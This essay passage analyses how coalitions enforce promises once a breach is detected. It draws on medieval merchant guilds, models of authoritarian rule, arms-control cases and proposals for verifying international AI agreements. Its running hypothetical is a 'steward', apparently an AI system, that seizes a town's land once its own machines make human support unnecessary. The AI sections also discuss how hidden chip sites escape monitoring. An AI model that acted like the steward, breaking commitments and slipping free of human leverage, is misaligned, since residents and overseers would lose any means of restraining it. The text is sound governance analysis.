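One city may be too slow or too weak to save the town, but the steward may depend on more than one party. Suppose the steward would gain 10 by taking the town's land. The town's crews still run the cooling plant, and the steward would lose 6 if they went on strike. It also buys precision parts from a neighbouring city, and would lose another 6 if that city boycotted it. The steward comes out 4 ahead if only one of them acts, but 2 behind if both do.

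Public proof of a breach can help people act together when each has too little power to matter alone. Their combined power may already be enough to rival the promisor's. This is the best reply to the claim that evidence is worthless without such power.

### A ruler who wrongs one group at a time

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats protecting citizens' rights as a coordination problem. In Weingast's model, a ruler can respect the rights of two groups of citizens or violate those of one. Each group then decides whether to resist. The ruler loses power if both groups resist and keeps it if only one does. A group that resists loses something by doing so, even when the resistance succeeds.

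Suppose the two groups are the town and the city, and each loses 1 by resisting. If the homes are worth 10 to the residents, the crews will strike as long as they expect the city to join them. The city would lose 1 and save nothing of its own, so it does better by staying out, however convincing the proof is. The steward ends up 4 ahead if only the town resists, so it could make staying out even more attractive by offering the city 3 of that in better prices.

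The city may think differently if it expects to deal with the steward for years. Its own land could be next, and by then the town may be unable or unwilling to help. If that land is worth 10 to the city, a boycott that costs 1 is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of losing the land by more than 10 percentage points. If boycotting also means giving up the offer of 3, it has to lower the chance by more than 40 points.

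When the game repeats, it can have more than one stable outcome. The two groups may defend each other, so the ruler does best by respecting both. But each group may also not resist because it expects the other not to, and then the ruler can exploit one of them with the other's support. Weingast thinks citizens have trouble escaping this second outcome on their own, because groups in different positions disagree about what counts as a violation. A constitution can help by stating in advance which acts both groups will resist. The steward's promise could do the same if the town and the city both treated a forced move as a violation to resist. The signed order in the log would then be evidence to both that the steward had committed one.

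### Knowing that others know

A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on without end. This is a much stronger condition than everyone knowing the fact.

Suppose there is no public log, and an engineer privately sends one copy of the order to the crews and another to the city council. Neither group knows whether the other has heard. The crews will strike only if they expect a boycott. Both groups wait, although each would act if it were sure the other would. The engineer could tell the crews that he also wrote to the council, but the council might still doubt that the crews knew this, and so expect them to hesitate. If he read the order aloud to both groups in one room, all these doubts would disappear, because each group would see the other listening.

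A transparency log with independent witnesses comes close to creating common knowledge. The town and the city can confirm that they hold the same version, and each knows that the other can too. But an entry in a public log can go unnoticed, as the false certificates for 1.1.1.1 did, so somebody also has to announce it where both sides will hear. Even if the crews and the council watch the order go out together, so that the breach is common knowledge, each may still expect the other to do nothing.

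Dragu and Polborn apply the idea to the officials whom a government asks to carry out violations. An official may be willing to refuse an unlawful order only if her colleagues will also refuse. If human rights laws are common knowledge, she can use them to predict what the others will do, so publicising those laws might improve a government's behaviour. The town would gain little from this, because the steward's trucks have no drivers who could refuse. Its best hope of a refusal would be for separate AI systems to run the trucks and have their own reasons to act together.

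### Why a single merchant could not restrain a ruler

In 1994, Avner Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast used similar reasoning to explain the merchant guilds of medieval Europe. *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* (Greif, 2006) restates their argument and gives the historical cases.

A ruler who wanted trade could promise foreign merchants safety. Once they had arrived with their goods, he was tempted to rob them or let others do it. In Boston, England, around 1241, a Flemish merchant accused an English trader of not repaying a loan, and a crowd of English merchants beat the Flemings, put six of them in the stocks and took their silver. The victims of such attacks could seldom send an army, because fortifications at the time favoured the defender and an expedition to a distant port was expensive and risky. But they could stop coming, and the ruler would lose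 the taxes they paid.

Whether this deterred him depended on how many merchants he had. Suppose a ruler can seize a cargo worth 20, but its owner then never returns. If he weights the future at 0.9, as before, a permanent loss of 1 a year counts as 9 today. When ten merchants visit, each adds 5 a year to his income after costs, so robbing one gains him 20 but loses him 45. When a hundred visit, the market is so crowded that losing one merchant lowers his income by only 1 a year, so robbing one gains him 20 and loses him only 9.

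Greif shows that, in general, when trade reaches the volume that produces the most value overall, the last merchant's future taxes are worth almost nothing to the ruler. A boycott by the victim alone therefore protects merchants only while trade stays small.

But if the hundred merchants together bring in 300 a year and all of them boycott, the ruler loses 2,700 in present value, more than any single cargo is worth.

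Around 1050, the Muslim ruler of Sicily charged the Maghribi traders, a group of Jewish merchants, a 10% tariff on imports instead of the 5% that Islamic law specified. They stopped trading with Sicily and sent their goods to Tunisia. After a year the ruler withdrew the extra charge. The Maghribis had no formal guild, but the tariff hit all of them, so none had to be persuaded to care about someone else's loss, and a rival port was ready to take their goods.

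### Why news of the abuse was not enough

More often a ruler could choose which merchants to harm. Two attacks on the Genoese quarter of Constantinople in the twelfth century left the other Italian merchants there unharmed. Greif gives two reasons why news of such an attack would not be enough to produce a joint boycott.

Merchants often couldn't agree on whether a ruler had broken his word, because agreements were vague, news travelled slowly, and each side had its own account. If only the victims and their friends responded, the ruler lost a few merchants he could easily spare. A public log would have helped with the slow news and conflicting accounts, but not with the vague agreements.

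The second problem would remain even with perfect evidence. As more merchants join a boycott, each one who ignores it becomes more valuable to the ruler and can get better terms. Suppose ninety of the hundred stay away. The ten who still visit are now worth 5 a year each, so the ruler would lose by robbing them. They therefore have every reason to believe him if he promises them safety.

The guild dealt with both problems. It decided when an embargo began and ended, so members didn't have to guess what the others would do. In 1261, merchants from five towns, including Ghent and Ypres, agreed to stop buying from any English wool seller who cheated one of them and refused to make amends. They appointed one man in each town to judge complaints.

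Guilds could also expel members who broke an embargo. Many guilds had exclusive trading rights at home, which made membership valuable. Genoa's government, which acted as a guild for its merchants, banned trade with Tabriz after the city's ruler confiscated the goods of many Genoese in 1340. Three years later a merchant named Tommaso Gentile fell ill in the Pamir mountains on his way to China and took the shortest road home, which ran through Tabriz. His father had to explain this to the board of overseas trade, which accepted the excuse because Tommaso had carried no merchandise.

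The ban got the ruler to promise compensation and better treatment in 1344. The Genoese went back to trading before they knew whether he would keep his promise, and people in his territory robbed and killed many of them. When a later ruler invited the Italians to return, they stayed away because he couldn't offer guarantees they trusted.

### How the Germans learned to boycott Bruges

In 1280, German merchants and most of the other foreigners in Bruges moved their business to Aardenburg in protest at constant abuses. Bruges negotiated for two years and signed a new agreement. It then respected the rights of the Italians and Spaniards but kept mistreating the Germans.

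Greif's explanation is that the Kontor, the Germans' organisation in Bruges, had authority only over Germans in the city. It couldn't stop a merchant in Lübeck or Cologne from coming to Bruges during an embargo. Bruges had seen that the boycott succeeded because everyone joined, and that the Germans couldn't repeat it alone.

This changed as the German towns began to act together in a league, the Hansa. In 1284 they cut off grain and other food to Norway after Norwegians had plundered a German ship, and they posted vessels in the Danish Straits to catch smugglers. A famine forced Norway to make amends. When Bremen refused to take part, the other towns shut its merchants out of every Kontor, as the league's trading posts abroad were called. From 1307 to 1309 the Germans boycotted Bruges without other foreign merchants, and this time Bruges kept the resulting agreement. Trade in Flanders grew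 for the next fifty years.

In 1358 the Hansa imposed another embargo. Bruges tried to break it by offering privileges to individual towns, including Cologne, just as the steward might offer the city better prices. Cologne refused, and Bruges came to terms in 1360.

### What the critics dispute

Dessí and Ogilvie (2004), in *The Political Economy of Merchant Guilds*, reject this account of why guilds existed. They point out that the great majority were local bodies whose members traded in their own town, where their ruler could punish them for a boycott. Only a minority set up branches abroad, and those relied on their home governments for support. When the ruler of Ceuta seized Genoese goods in 1231, for example, the Genoese fleet attacked him.

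Dessí and Ogilvie also find no evidence that merchants were safer when rulers gave guarantees to guilds instead of individuals. Guilds also put merchants in danger, since rival groups often fought in foreign cities. In their alternative model, rulers sold guilds a monopoly for regular payments, and both profited at the expense of consumers. Ogilvie later argued in a 2011 book that guilds lasted because they moved wealth from the rest of society to powerful merchants and rulers.

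This criticism weakens the claim that guilds made trade secure for everybody more than the claim that a joint boycott could hurt a ruler, since the embargoes on Sicily and Bruges did happen. It also suggests that a coalition of cities strong enough to restrain the steward could use that strength to get cheap power for themselves and leave the town's residents without help.

von der Fehr and Harbord (2018), in *On the Enforcement of Trade Embargoes by the Merchant Guilds*, accept that embargoes mattered but doubt that guilds needed to discipline their members. Bremen's merchants traded successfully outside the Hansa for 74 years after their expulsion, and the historical literature has almost no cases of a guild expelling an individual for breaking an embargo. Von der Fehr and Harbord think the explanation lies in another practice. Guilds demanded compensation for the victims and promised to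 return once the ruler had paid.

In the earlier example, ten merchants who ignore the embargo might bring the ruler 60 a year, worth 540 today. If he compensates the victim for the cargo worth 20, the whole guild returns with trade worth 2,700, so he wants to pay. Once the market is full again, each embargo breaker's trade is worth only 1 a year to him. He then gains more by seizing their cargoes, because the guild won't defend them. Merchants can foresee this, so they stay away during the embargo without anyone threatening them.

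In this model, a guild still has to limit its membership, and rulers have to be able to protect members but not outsiders. A rival guild might also take over the trade. If these conditions hold, the town's supporters could do without a way to punish one another. They would have to announce that they will resume dealings when the residents have their homes back, and the steward would have to want those dealings enough to meet that condition.

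### A leader who creates a court that can remove him

A ruler may even want others to have power over him. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) asks how a leader persuades anyone to fight for him. His captains fight now in return for a share of the income later, but once he has won, he may be tempted not to pay them. If the captains have no contact with one another, he can cheat one and lose only that captain's support.

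In Myerson's example, an island yields an income of 90 a year, and a challenger appears every five years on average. The leader and each rival have 30 captains, and each captain needs 2.5 a year to make the fighting worthwhile. Paying them costs the leader 75 a year and leaves him 15. His position is worth 100 to him if he keeps his word, allowing for the risk of defeat and discounting the future at 5%.

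Suppose he pays nobody. If the captains can only refuse to fight for him next time, he keeps the full 90 a year until the next challenger arrives, which is worth 360. He would therefore cheat, and since the captains know this, none of them will support him in the first place. If they can meet and depose him at once, cheating is worth nothing, so he prefers to pay and keep the 100.

Myerson calls the meeting of supporters a court. A weak court can only withhold help at the next challenge, while a strong court can bring the leader down immediately. In the example, a leader with a weak court can't credibly recruit anyone against rivals with more than about 16 captains. With a strong court, he can raise a force against rivals with up to 38. Making himself removable helps him recruit because nobody would trust him otherwise.

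A steward that still needed human support could copy Myerson's leader, for instance by letting several cities jointly control its power supply. But the leader accepts a court because he has rivals to defeat, so a steward without rivals would lack that reason to accept one.

A leader's court also protects only the people its members care about. Myerson notes that a leader might lose no support by cheating people whom his courtiers regard as aliens. A written constitution can restrain him if the courtiers would take a violation as a sign that he might cheat them next. If the cities that share control of the power supply didn't care what happened to the town, its residents could show them the signed order and get no help.

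### How much power makes evidence useful

In *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, Boix and Svolik work out when information about cheating helps a ruler's allies. The ruler holds a share λ of the country's power, and whoever governs needs a share κ. If λ is above κ, he can rule alone. Otherwise he needs allies who hold the difference, and he promises them part of the benefits of government.

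Say κ is 60% and the ruler holds 20%. He recruits allies with another 40%, which leaves 40% in the hands of outsiders. A challenger who wants to govern without him also needs 60%, so he must win over all the outsiders plus allies holding 20%. That is half of the ruler's allies. In general, the fraction who have to defect is

ρ* = (2κ − 1) ÷ (κ − λ)

If the ruler's share grows to 30%, two thirds of his allies have to defect to replace him, and at 40% all of them do. Above 40%, everyone else combined holds less than the 60% needed to govern, so the allies can no longer threaten to replace him, even though he still needs their support until he reaches 60% himself. Boix and Svolik leave this middle range out of their model.

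The model then adds secrecy. The government produces benefits to share in a good year and none in a crisis, and only the ruler knows which kind of year it is. If he pays nothing and blames a crisis, the allies can't tell whether he is lying, so they have to consider rebelling every time. So even an honest ruler risks losing power in a crisis. That makes his future in office worth less to him, which gives him less reason to protect it by being honest.

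An institution such as a council that reviews the accounts removes the suspicion. The allies then rebel only when the ruler has really cheated. He keeps his promise if his weight on the future, δ, is at least

- a ÷ [a + φ(π − a)] without the institution, or
- a ÷ [a + φπ(1 − a)] with it.

Here a is the total share of the benefits promised to the allies, π is the chance of a good year, and φ is the chance that a rebellion succeeds once the ruler has stopped paying. The table sets a at 40% and π at 60%, and the last column assumes a ruler with a δ of 0.75.

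| Chance that a rebellion succeeds | Lowest δ without the institution | Lowest δ with it | Does this ruler keep his promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.71 | 0.58 | Yes, in both cases |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.69 | Only with the institution |
| 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | No |
| 0% | 1 | 1 | No |

In the top row, the allies are strong enough to make the ruler comply even though they can't check what he tells them, but the council still prevents needless rebellions. In the second row, whether he complies depends on whether the allies have reliable information. In the third, reliable information makes him easier to restrain, but not enough to make him comply. In the last row no ruler complies, because δ is always below 1.

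### Legislatures in dictatorships

The Soviet Politburo, the committee at the top of the Communist Party, fits this pattern. Boix and Svolik describe it as a working institution until the purges of 1936 to 1938, after which Stalin had enough power to rule alone. Its formal rules hardly changed, but he now chose who attended, and the real decisions were made at informal, unrecorded meetings, often late at night. When his health declined and he was often away from Moscow, his colleagues began meeting regularly without him, with agendas and clear rules. They met 39 times in 1950 and 42 times in 1952.

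Boix and Svolik also tested the theory on dictatorships from 1950 to 1999. They couldn't measure a dictator's power directly, so they used indirect signs. A dictator whose country exports a single product can control its wealth with fewer allies, and one with a foreign patron also needs less help at home. The theory predicts that both are less likely to have a legislature.

The results mostly agreed. A dictator with a highly diversified economy had about a one in eight chance of setting up a legislature in a given year, compared with one in 28 if the country exported only one product. After the Cold War, when the superpowers cut back their support, the chance in single-product economies rose from 3.6% to 6.9%. But oil exports had no statistically significant effect, even though oil is the obvious example of wealth a ruler can control.

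Dictators with legislatures stayed in office for 8.5 years on average, compared with 6.1 years for those without. After adjusting for factors such as income and regime type, Boix and Svolik estimated that having a legislature cut the risk of a coup to about one-eighth.

These are correlations, and the end of the Cold War changed much besides foreign aid. A secure dictator may also be more willing to allow a legislature. The study measured how long dictators lasted, not how they treated their subjects. Better information seems to have helped rulers and their allies keep a bargain that may have come at everyone else's expense.

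### Shared beliefs or the balance of power

Myerson disagrees with Boix and Svolik about why a rebellion succeeds. Myerson traces political power to shared expectations. He imagines two peasants arriving at the same ripe field. If both claim the harvest, they fight, but if one defers, the other profits. When a recognised leader names one of them, that peasant claims the field and the other gives way, because each expects the other to follow the ruling. The leader needs no soldiers for this. By the same logic, he can fall as soon as his supporters expect one another to desert him.

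Boix and Svolik accept that this is possible in principle but doubt that people facing such high stakes would rely on it. In their model, too, beliefs would decide everything if all the allies knew exactly what the challenger was offering. But conspirators talk in secret, so each ally has only her own slightly inaccurate estimate. With that one change the model has a single outcome, in which an ally rebels if she puts the offer above

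ρ* × (r + b)

where b is what the ruler pays her and r is the punishment for joining a failed rebellion. If both are 1 and half the allies must defect, she rebels when the offer looks better than 1. If two thirds must defect, it has to look better than 1.33. If the ruler has stopped paying her, b is 0 and the two figures are halved. The balance of power and the payments now determine the result, and there is nothing left for a custom or a constitution to settle.

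A public log can make the breach common knowledge, but that wouldn't necessarily settle the dispute in Myerson's favour. The allies in Boix and Svolik's model are unsure what they would gain by rebelling, and the log wouldn't show them this.

Stalin is a harder case for Myerson, who treats him as an exception. In Myerson's account, a tyrant can spread so much suspicion that his courtiers never coordinate, but that would mean his early supporters badly misjudged him. Boix and Svolik don't need an exception, because they think Stalin had become too strong. As their account predicts, his colleagues became more independent when the war and later his illness weakened his hold, though a dictator's illness also changes what people expect of one another.

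If people in the town obeyed the steward because they expected others to obey, a breach that everybody saw could quickly end the steward's power. Control over trucks and power stations that take orders directly doesn't depend on such expectations, so the balance of power matters more as machines replace people.

### Rights with an organisation behind them

If joint action restrains a government, constitutional rights that help people organise should be respected more than others. Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg tested this in *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016). Using several statistical methods, they compared what the constitutions of 186 countries promised on six political rights with how far each government respected those rights in practice.

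Organisational rights, such as the right to form a union or a political party, were associated with better treatment, but individual rights, such as free speech, were not. Chilton and Versteeg's explanation is that a union has members, money and a direct interest in defending its right to exist, while a person whom the government has silenced usually has to fight alone. In a separate 2015 study, they found no evidence that constitutional bans on torture had reduced torture.

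Countries with strong unions may be more likely to write union rights into their constitutions, in which case the unions would explain both the text and the good treatment. The results also don't rule out that better evidence would help. Torture usually happens in secret, so a ban may fail both because nobody can prove a violation and because the victims aren't organised. A tamper-evident record could help prove violations. It might also give scattered victims a reason to find one another and organise.

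The town and the city could also sign a pact under which any logged order to move either population triggers both the strike and the boycott, and dealings resume once the people are home. As long as the two threats are together worth 12, a steward that wants land worth 10 has reason not to take it.

Once the steward's own machines run the cooling plant, only the boycott still hurts it. Both councils see the order, each knows the other has seen it, and the city stops selling parts, as agreed, but the steward keeps the land and still comes out 4 ahead. The residents can use the proof to look for another ally, and a city that supplied the steward's copper might restore the threat. If the steward can do without the residents and both cities, it can ignore their pact without losing anything.

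## What followed detected breaches: arms control and AI rules

Most governments have something to lose, unlike a steward that can do without everyone else. Other countries have caught several of them breaking arms control treaties, with very different results. The Soviet Union tore down an illegal radar station, while North Korea openly broke inspectors' seals and went on to test a nuclear bomb.

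### Discourage, circumvent or absorb

In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), a memorandum for the American research institute RAND, Fred Iklé argued that the risk of detection alone probably wouldn't deter a violator. Governments were then negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and most of the debate was about how to detect secret tests. Iklé developed his argument in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?". *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) summarised the article and compared it with the forty years that followed.

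Iklé warned that even near-certain detection won't deter a country that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". The steward could do all three. It could discourage the neighbouring city from boycotting it by threatening to stop the food deliveries. If the city boycotted it anyway, the steward could reduce the harm by circumventing the boycott and buying parts elsewhere, or by absorbing it and running its factories with worse parts for a year.

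Iklé thought world opinion had little force because "memory is so short", and that it would rarely lead to political or military changes that hurt the violator. He thought even the injured country might let the matter drop if other plans seemed more important than reversing something already done. He expected economic and political sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and doubted that they would work at all without military measures behind them.

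He divided the military measures into restorative ones, which bring about the situation that would have existed without the treaty, and punitive ones, which leave the violator worse off than in that situation.

Suppose two countries have agreed not to test nuclear weapons, and a secret test would be worth 10 to one of them. Inspectors have a 90% chance of detecting it. If the other country responds only by testing too, the violator ends up at 0, so cheating is still worth 1 on average. Iklé described the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". If the other country instead builds up its forces until the violator is 5 worse off than if it had complied, cheating leaves the violator 3.5 worse off on average.

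Punishing a breach also burdens the country that does it. Iklé wrote of a "double sacrifice", in which the injured country has to spend more on defence and risk a sharper military competition. A country that doubts its opponent will accept these burdens has less reason to comply.

The example assumes that the violator places no value on the treaty. If the treaty is worth 3 to it, a purely restorative response is enough to deter a breach, because a 90% chance of losing 3 outweighs a 10% chance of gaining 10. In practice, it has mattered a great deal whether the violator wanted the treaty to survive.

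### More tools, but little restored compliance

By 2001 the United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, and governments had many more ways to respond to a breach than Iklé had foreseen. Roberts lists standing commissions that handle disputes, sanctions that many countries apply together, and penalties on particular companies. The treaty banning chemical weapons restricts sales of certain chemicals to countries that refuse to join. The most serious cases go to the United Nations Security Council, which can authorise force. Force had also become more realistic, because the main violators were now smaller countries and attacking them didn't risk a war between superpowers.

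Even so, Roberts found few cases in which anyone had restored compliance, except after a change of regime. He concluded that the problem had hardly changed since 1961, even though the circumstances were fundamentally different.

One reason was that a breach often threatened only the violator's neighbours. Middle Eastern countries showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian countries showed little interest in Iraq's weapons.

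Governments also distrusted one another's evidence. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxic weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but failed to prove it. Many friendly governments concluded that they couldn't rely on American evidence. Records that anyone could check would have helped. But Roberts suspects that some governments found it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to help punish anyone. If so, better records would remove only one of their excuses for not acting.

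Iraq is an example of how a coalition can become too divided to enforce an agreement. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and sent inspectors to make sure it did. For several years the Council's permanent members backed the inspectors. Then some of them wanted to trade in Iraqi oil again, and some suspected the United States would keep the sanctions in place until Saddam Hussein fell, whatever the inspectors found. By early 1998, according to Roberts, Iraq had divided the Council enough to be sure that the Council wouldn't authorise military action.

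Roberts, like most Western analysts at the time, believed that Iraq still had illegal weapons programmes. American and British forces invaded in March 2003, largely for that reason. Investigators then found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991. Reliable records can therefore protect the accused as well as the victims, because a country with enough power to act on bad evidence can punish a breach that has already ended.

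### North Korea breaks the seals

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, promising not to build nuclear weapons. In 1992, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found that samples from North Korea's plants didn't match what it had declared about its plutonium. North Korea threatened to leave the treaty. In 1994 it reached a deal with the United States, the Agreed Framework, under which it froze its reactor and plutonium plant at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

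Roberts reports that the American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, said sanctions played an important part in North Korea's decision. But China had made clear that it would not accept them, and neither China nor Russia would have supported a war.

The IAEA monitored the frozen plants with seals and cameras, which are among the simplest tamper-evident devices. In October 2002, American officials confronted North Korea over a suspected secret programme to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. The United States and its partners stopped the fuel oil shipments the next month. In December, North Korea announced that it would restart the reactor, broke the seals and disabled the cameras. The table shows what followed.

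| Date | What North Korea did | How others responded |
|---|---|---|
| December 2002 | Broke the seals and expelled the inspectors | The IAEA's board called on it to let them return |
| January 2003 | Announced that it was leaving the treaty | The board referred the case to the Security Council, which expressed concern in April but took no action |
| 2003 to 2005 | Said that it had extracted plutonium from its spent fuel, and later that it had nuclear weapons | Six countries, including the United States and China, held talks, and North Korea promised in September 2005 to give up its weapons |
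| October 2006 | Tested a nuclear weapon | Within a week the Security Council banned trade with it in major weapons, nuclear and missile technology, and luxury goods |

The seals made North Korea's breach clear to everyone. Other countries also knew roughly what it could do next, because inspectors had counted about 8,000 spent fuel rods at Yongbyon, which held enough plutonium for perhaps half a dozen bombs. Extracting the plutonium would take months, after which North Korea could hide it almost anywhere. Other countries therefore had roughly half a year to respond while they still knew where it was, and that period ended before the six-country talks began.

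North Korea used all three of Iklé's methods. It discouraged a response by saying that sanctions would mean war, and it had thousands of artillery pieces in range of the Seoul area. It circumvented its isolation by getting food and fuel from China, which feared a collapse on its border. Its rulers absorbed the remaining losses by passing them on to the population.

In the same months, the United States was preparing to invade Iraq. It went to war there on evidence that was wrong, but negotiated with North Korea, which had broken the seals in front of inspectors. The two decisions had many causes, but the harm a war with North Korea would likely cause seems to have mattered more than the strength of the evidence.

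Later pressure had some effect. In September 2005, the US Treasury accused a bank in Macau of laundering money for North Korea, and the bank froze about $25 million in North Korean funds. North Korea made the return of the money a condition for carrying out a new deal. In July 2007 it shut down the Yongbyon reactor and let inspectors back in. But it kept the weapons it had already built, expelled the inspectors again in April 2009 and tested a second bomb the next month.

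North Korea could also leave the treaty legally, since a member may withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. It had given notice in 1993 but suspended its withdrawal a day before it took effect, and it later claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. Other governments disputed this but never settled whether North Korea was still a member.

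### A treaty Russia no longer wanted

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles and inspected each other's sites to verify this. The ban remained in force after the right to inspect ended in 2001.

In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile with a forbidden range. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own, including that American missile defence launchers in Europe could fire banned missiles. The United States kept much of its evidence secret to protect its sources, and NATO's foreign ministers jointly endorsed the charge only in December 2018. The following month Russia showed the missile's launch container to journalists and foreign officers and said the missile had a range of 480 kilometres.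 The United States replied that seeing the container proved nothing about the missile's range.

A tamper-evident record of the test flights could have settled the argument about range and perhaps united the allies years earlier, but it is less clear that the record would have saved the treaty. The United States imposed sanctions on companies involved with the missile, began work on a similar weapon, and gave Russia 60 days to comply. The United States then left the treaty on 2 August 2019 and tested a ground-launched missile sixteen days later.

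The American withdrawal was a restorative measure, since each side could again build the missiles the treaty had banned. Russian leaders had complained for years that the treaty barred them from building missiles that countries nearer to them, such as China, could build. The withdrawal therefore released Russia from a promise it no longer wanted, and Russia kept the missile. The United States had its own worries about Chinese missiles, so it may not have strongly wanted the treaty either.

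### Why the Soviet Union dismantled its radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, because a radar deep inland could also help guide a defence. In 1983, American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It stood hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory.

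The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking spacecraft, which the treaty allowed. It let a group of American politicians visit the site in September 1987 and stopped construction the next month. It then offered to turn the station into an international space research centre. The United States insisted in 1988 that it would not conclude a new treaty on long-range nuclear weapons while the radar stood. In September 1989 the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it without conditions. A month later the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet legislature that the radar violated the treaty.

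The evidence was unusually good, because nobody could hide the radar or dispute which way it faced. But the United States had most of that evidence in 1983, and the Soviet Union did not concede until 1989, after its interests had changed. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, wanted arms cuts to relieve the Soviet economy, and the United States could refuse them. He also wanted to keep the ABM Treaty, because the United States was researching a large missile defence system. The radar gave the treaty's American critics a reason to abandon it. Losing the treaty would have been a real penalty for the Soviet Union in 1989, whereas losing the INF Treaty thirty years later was not a real penalty for Russia.

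It also helped that the radar was unfinished. The Soviet Union was giving up a future advantage rather than one it was already using, and Gorbachev could blame his predecessors for starting to build it. The six-year delay did little harm because the radar was not yet in use. Delay was more dangerous in North Korea's case because the plutonium already existed.

Historians can't separate the effect of American pressure from that of Gorbachev's own change in policy, and the case may support Roberts's view that compliance usually returns with a new government. Still, the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads, so nobody could have forced it to take down the radar. The United States had rival power over it in the broad sense, because it could withhold something the Soviet government wanted.

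### What AI agreements say about the next step

Researchers who design international agreements on AI have borrowed heavily from arms control, including the practice of addressing detection first. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check whether a country is breaking rules on large-scale AI. Three use technology: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies.

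The six methods overlap, so one can catch what another misses. But a country that wants to cheat will look for where it is least likely to be caught. If the methods together have a 95% chance of finding a forbidden training run in a known data centre and a 40% chance of finding one in a hidden data centre, the country will use a hidden one, and its chance of being caught will be 40%.

Baker and colleagues say that somebody must still penalise or stop a violator, and that they don't cover this step. They point out that in nuclear inspections, the IAEA likewise establishes the facts and then refers apparent violations to governments, mainly through the Security Council. This division of labour makes sense because inspectors who also decided on sanctions might look less impartial. But when the IAEA referred North Korea to the Council in 2003, the Council did nothing for three years.

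Baker and colleagues list possible responses to a breach. Other countries could break the same rules, impose sanctions, stop selling AI chips, withdraw military protection, stop sharing the benefits of AI, or attack by cyber or conventional means. All of these hurt both sides, so Baker and colleagues hope that the threat alone would be enough. For ambiguous signs, they suggest a gentler sequence: a request for clarification, closer inspections, a temporary pause of the suspicious computers, and then a partial penalty. This would reduce the risk of punishing a country that had complied, but each step uses up some of the response window.

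*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, also leaves sanctions, diplomacy and war to others, but it discusses a few kinds of enforcement that countries could build into the checks. Chips might need a licence to run, or might stop working if someone moves them. The location of the hardware matters too, because a government that leaves an agreement could seize any hardware on its territory.

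One scheme from Harack and colleagues lets the inspecting side withhold the results of a data centre's work. The data centre encrypts everything that leaves it, and the country that owns it can't decrypt the results without the inspecting side's help. If the country spends half a billion dollars training a model there, it gets nothing usable until the other side has checked the work and released the key. If the two sides fall out for good, the country has to train the model again somewhere else. This makes cheating in that data centre expensive, but the penalty can't be much larger than the cost of a second training run. Harack and colleagues don't claim that such built-in measures would be enough to make an agreement credible.

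Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, say more about enforcement. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that believes AI systems much more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction. Their draft agreement would ban large training runs and require countries to keep any group of more than 16 advanced chips in a monitored facility. The United States and China would lead the coalition behind it. If inspectors couldn't confirm what certain chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off and let inspectors check that they stayed off.

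Scher and colleagues acknowledge that detecting secret violations does not prevent open ones. The coalition would first try to counter open violations by keeping chips and chipmaking equipment away from countries outside the agreement. It would respond to a violator with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and members could then escalate to "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the violator's project.

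The time available to respond would depend on how many chips the violator already had. Scher and colleagues say that if the world had scrapped its AI chips and chip factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them, leaving plenty of time to intervene. Their draft agreement lets countries keep their chips because people benefit from existing AI services, so a government that expelled the inspectors could start a forbidden training run almost at once. Scher and colleagues accept this risk because they are optimistic that good verification and the political will to enforce the agreement would be enough to stop rogue states.

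The agreement would be hardest to enforce against its two leaders. If China broke it, the United States could resume its own AI projects, and vice versa. This would be a restorative response in Iklé's sense, but an odd one, because a government that believes superhuman AI would kill everyone has little reason to build it in retaliation, and the other government knows this. Either government could still impose sanctions or resort to sabotage, though sabotage would risk a war between nuclear powers.

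*The Closing Window* (2026) says that an agreement to restrain AI probably needs a credible threat of enforcement, in extreme cases perhaps military force, and that leaders may be unwilling to make such a threat. But it argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own countries would probably be worried enough to enforce the rules on others. This is plausible when an agreement is new, but Iklé's point about memory suggests that the worry could fade, particularly if the agreement works and no disaster happens. Leaders might also be very worried and still be unwilling to accept the consequences of enforcement, as they were over North Korea.

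*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) sorts the measures in eight such proposals into those for preventing misuse of monitored chips, keeping new chips from escaping monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as AI developers learn to do more with less hardware. A site with the equivalent of 10,000 NVIDIA H100s uses about 10 megawatts and has distinctive cooling equipment that satellites can see. A site with 100 fits in a shipping container and has no distinctive appearance. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of 16 chips, which is less than 1/600 of the number Koopmanschap and Barten consider mostly detectable.

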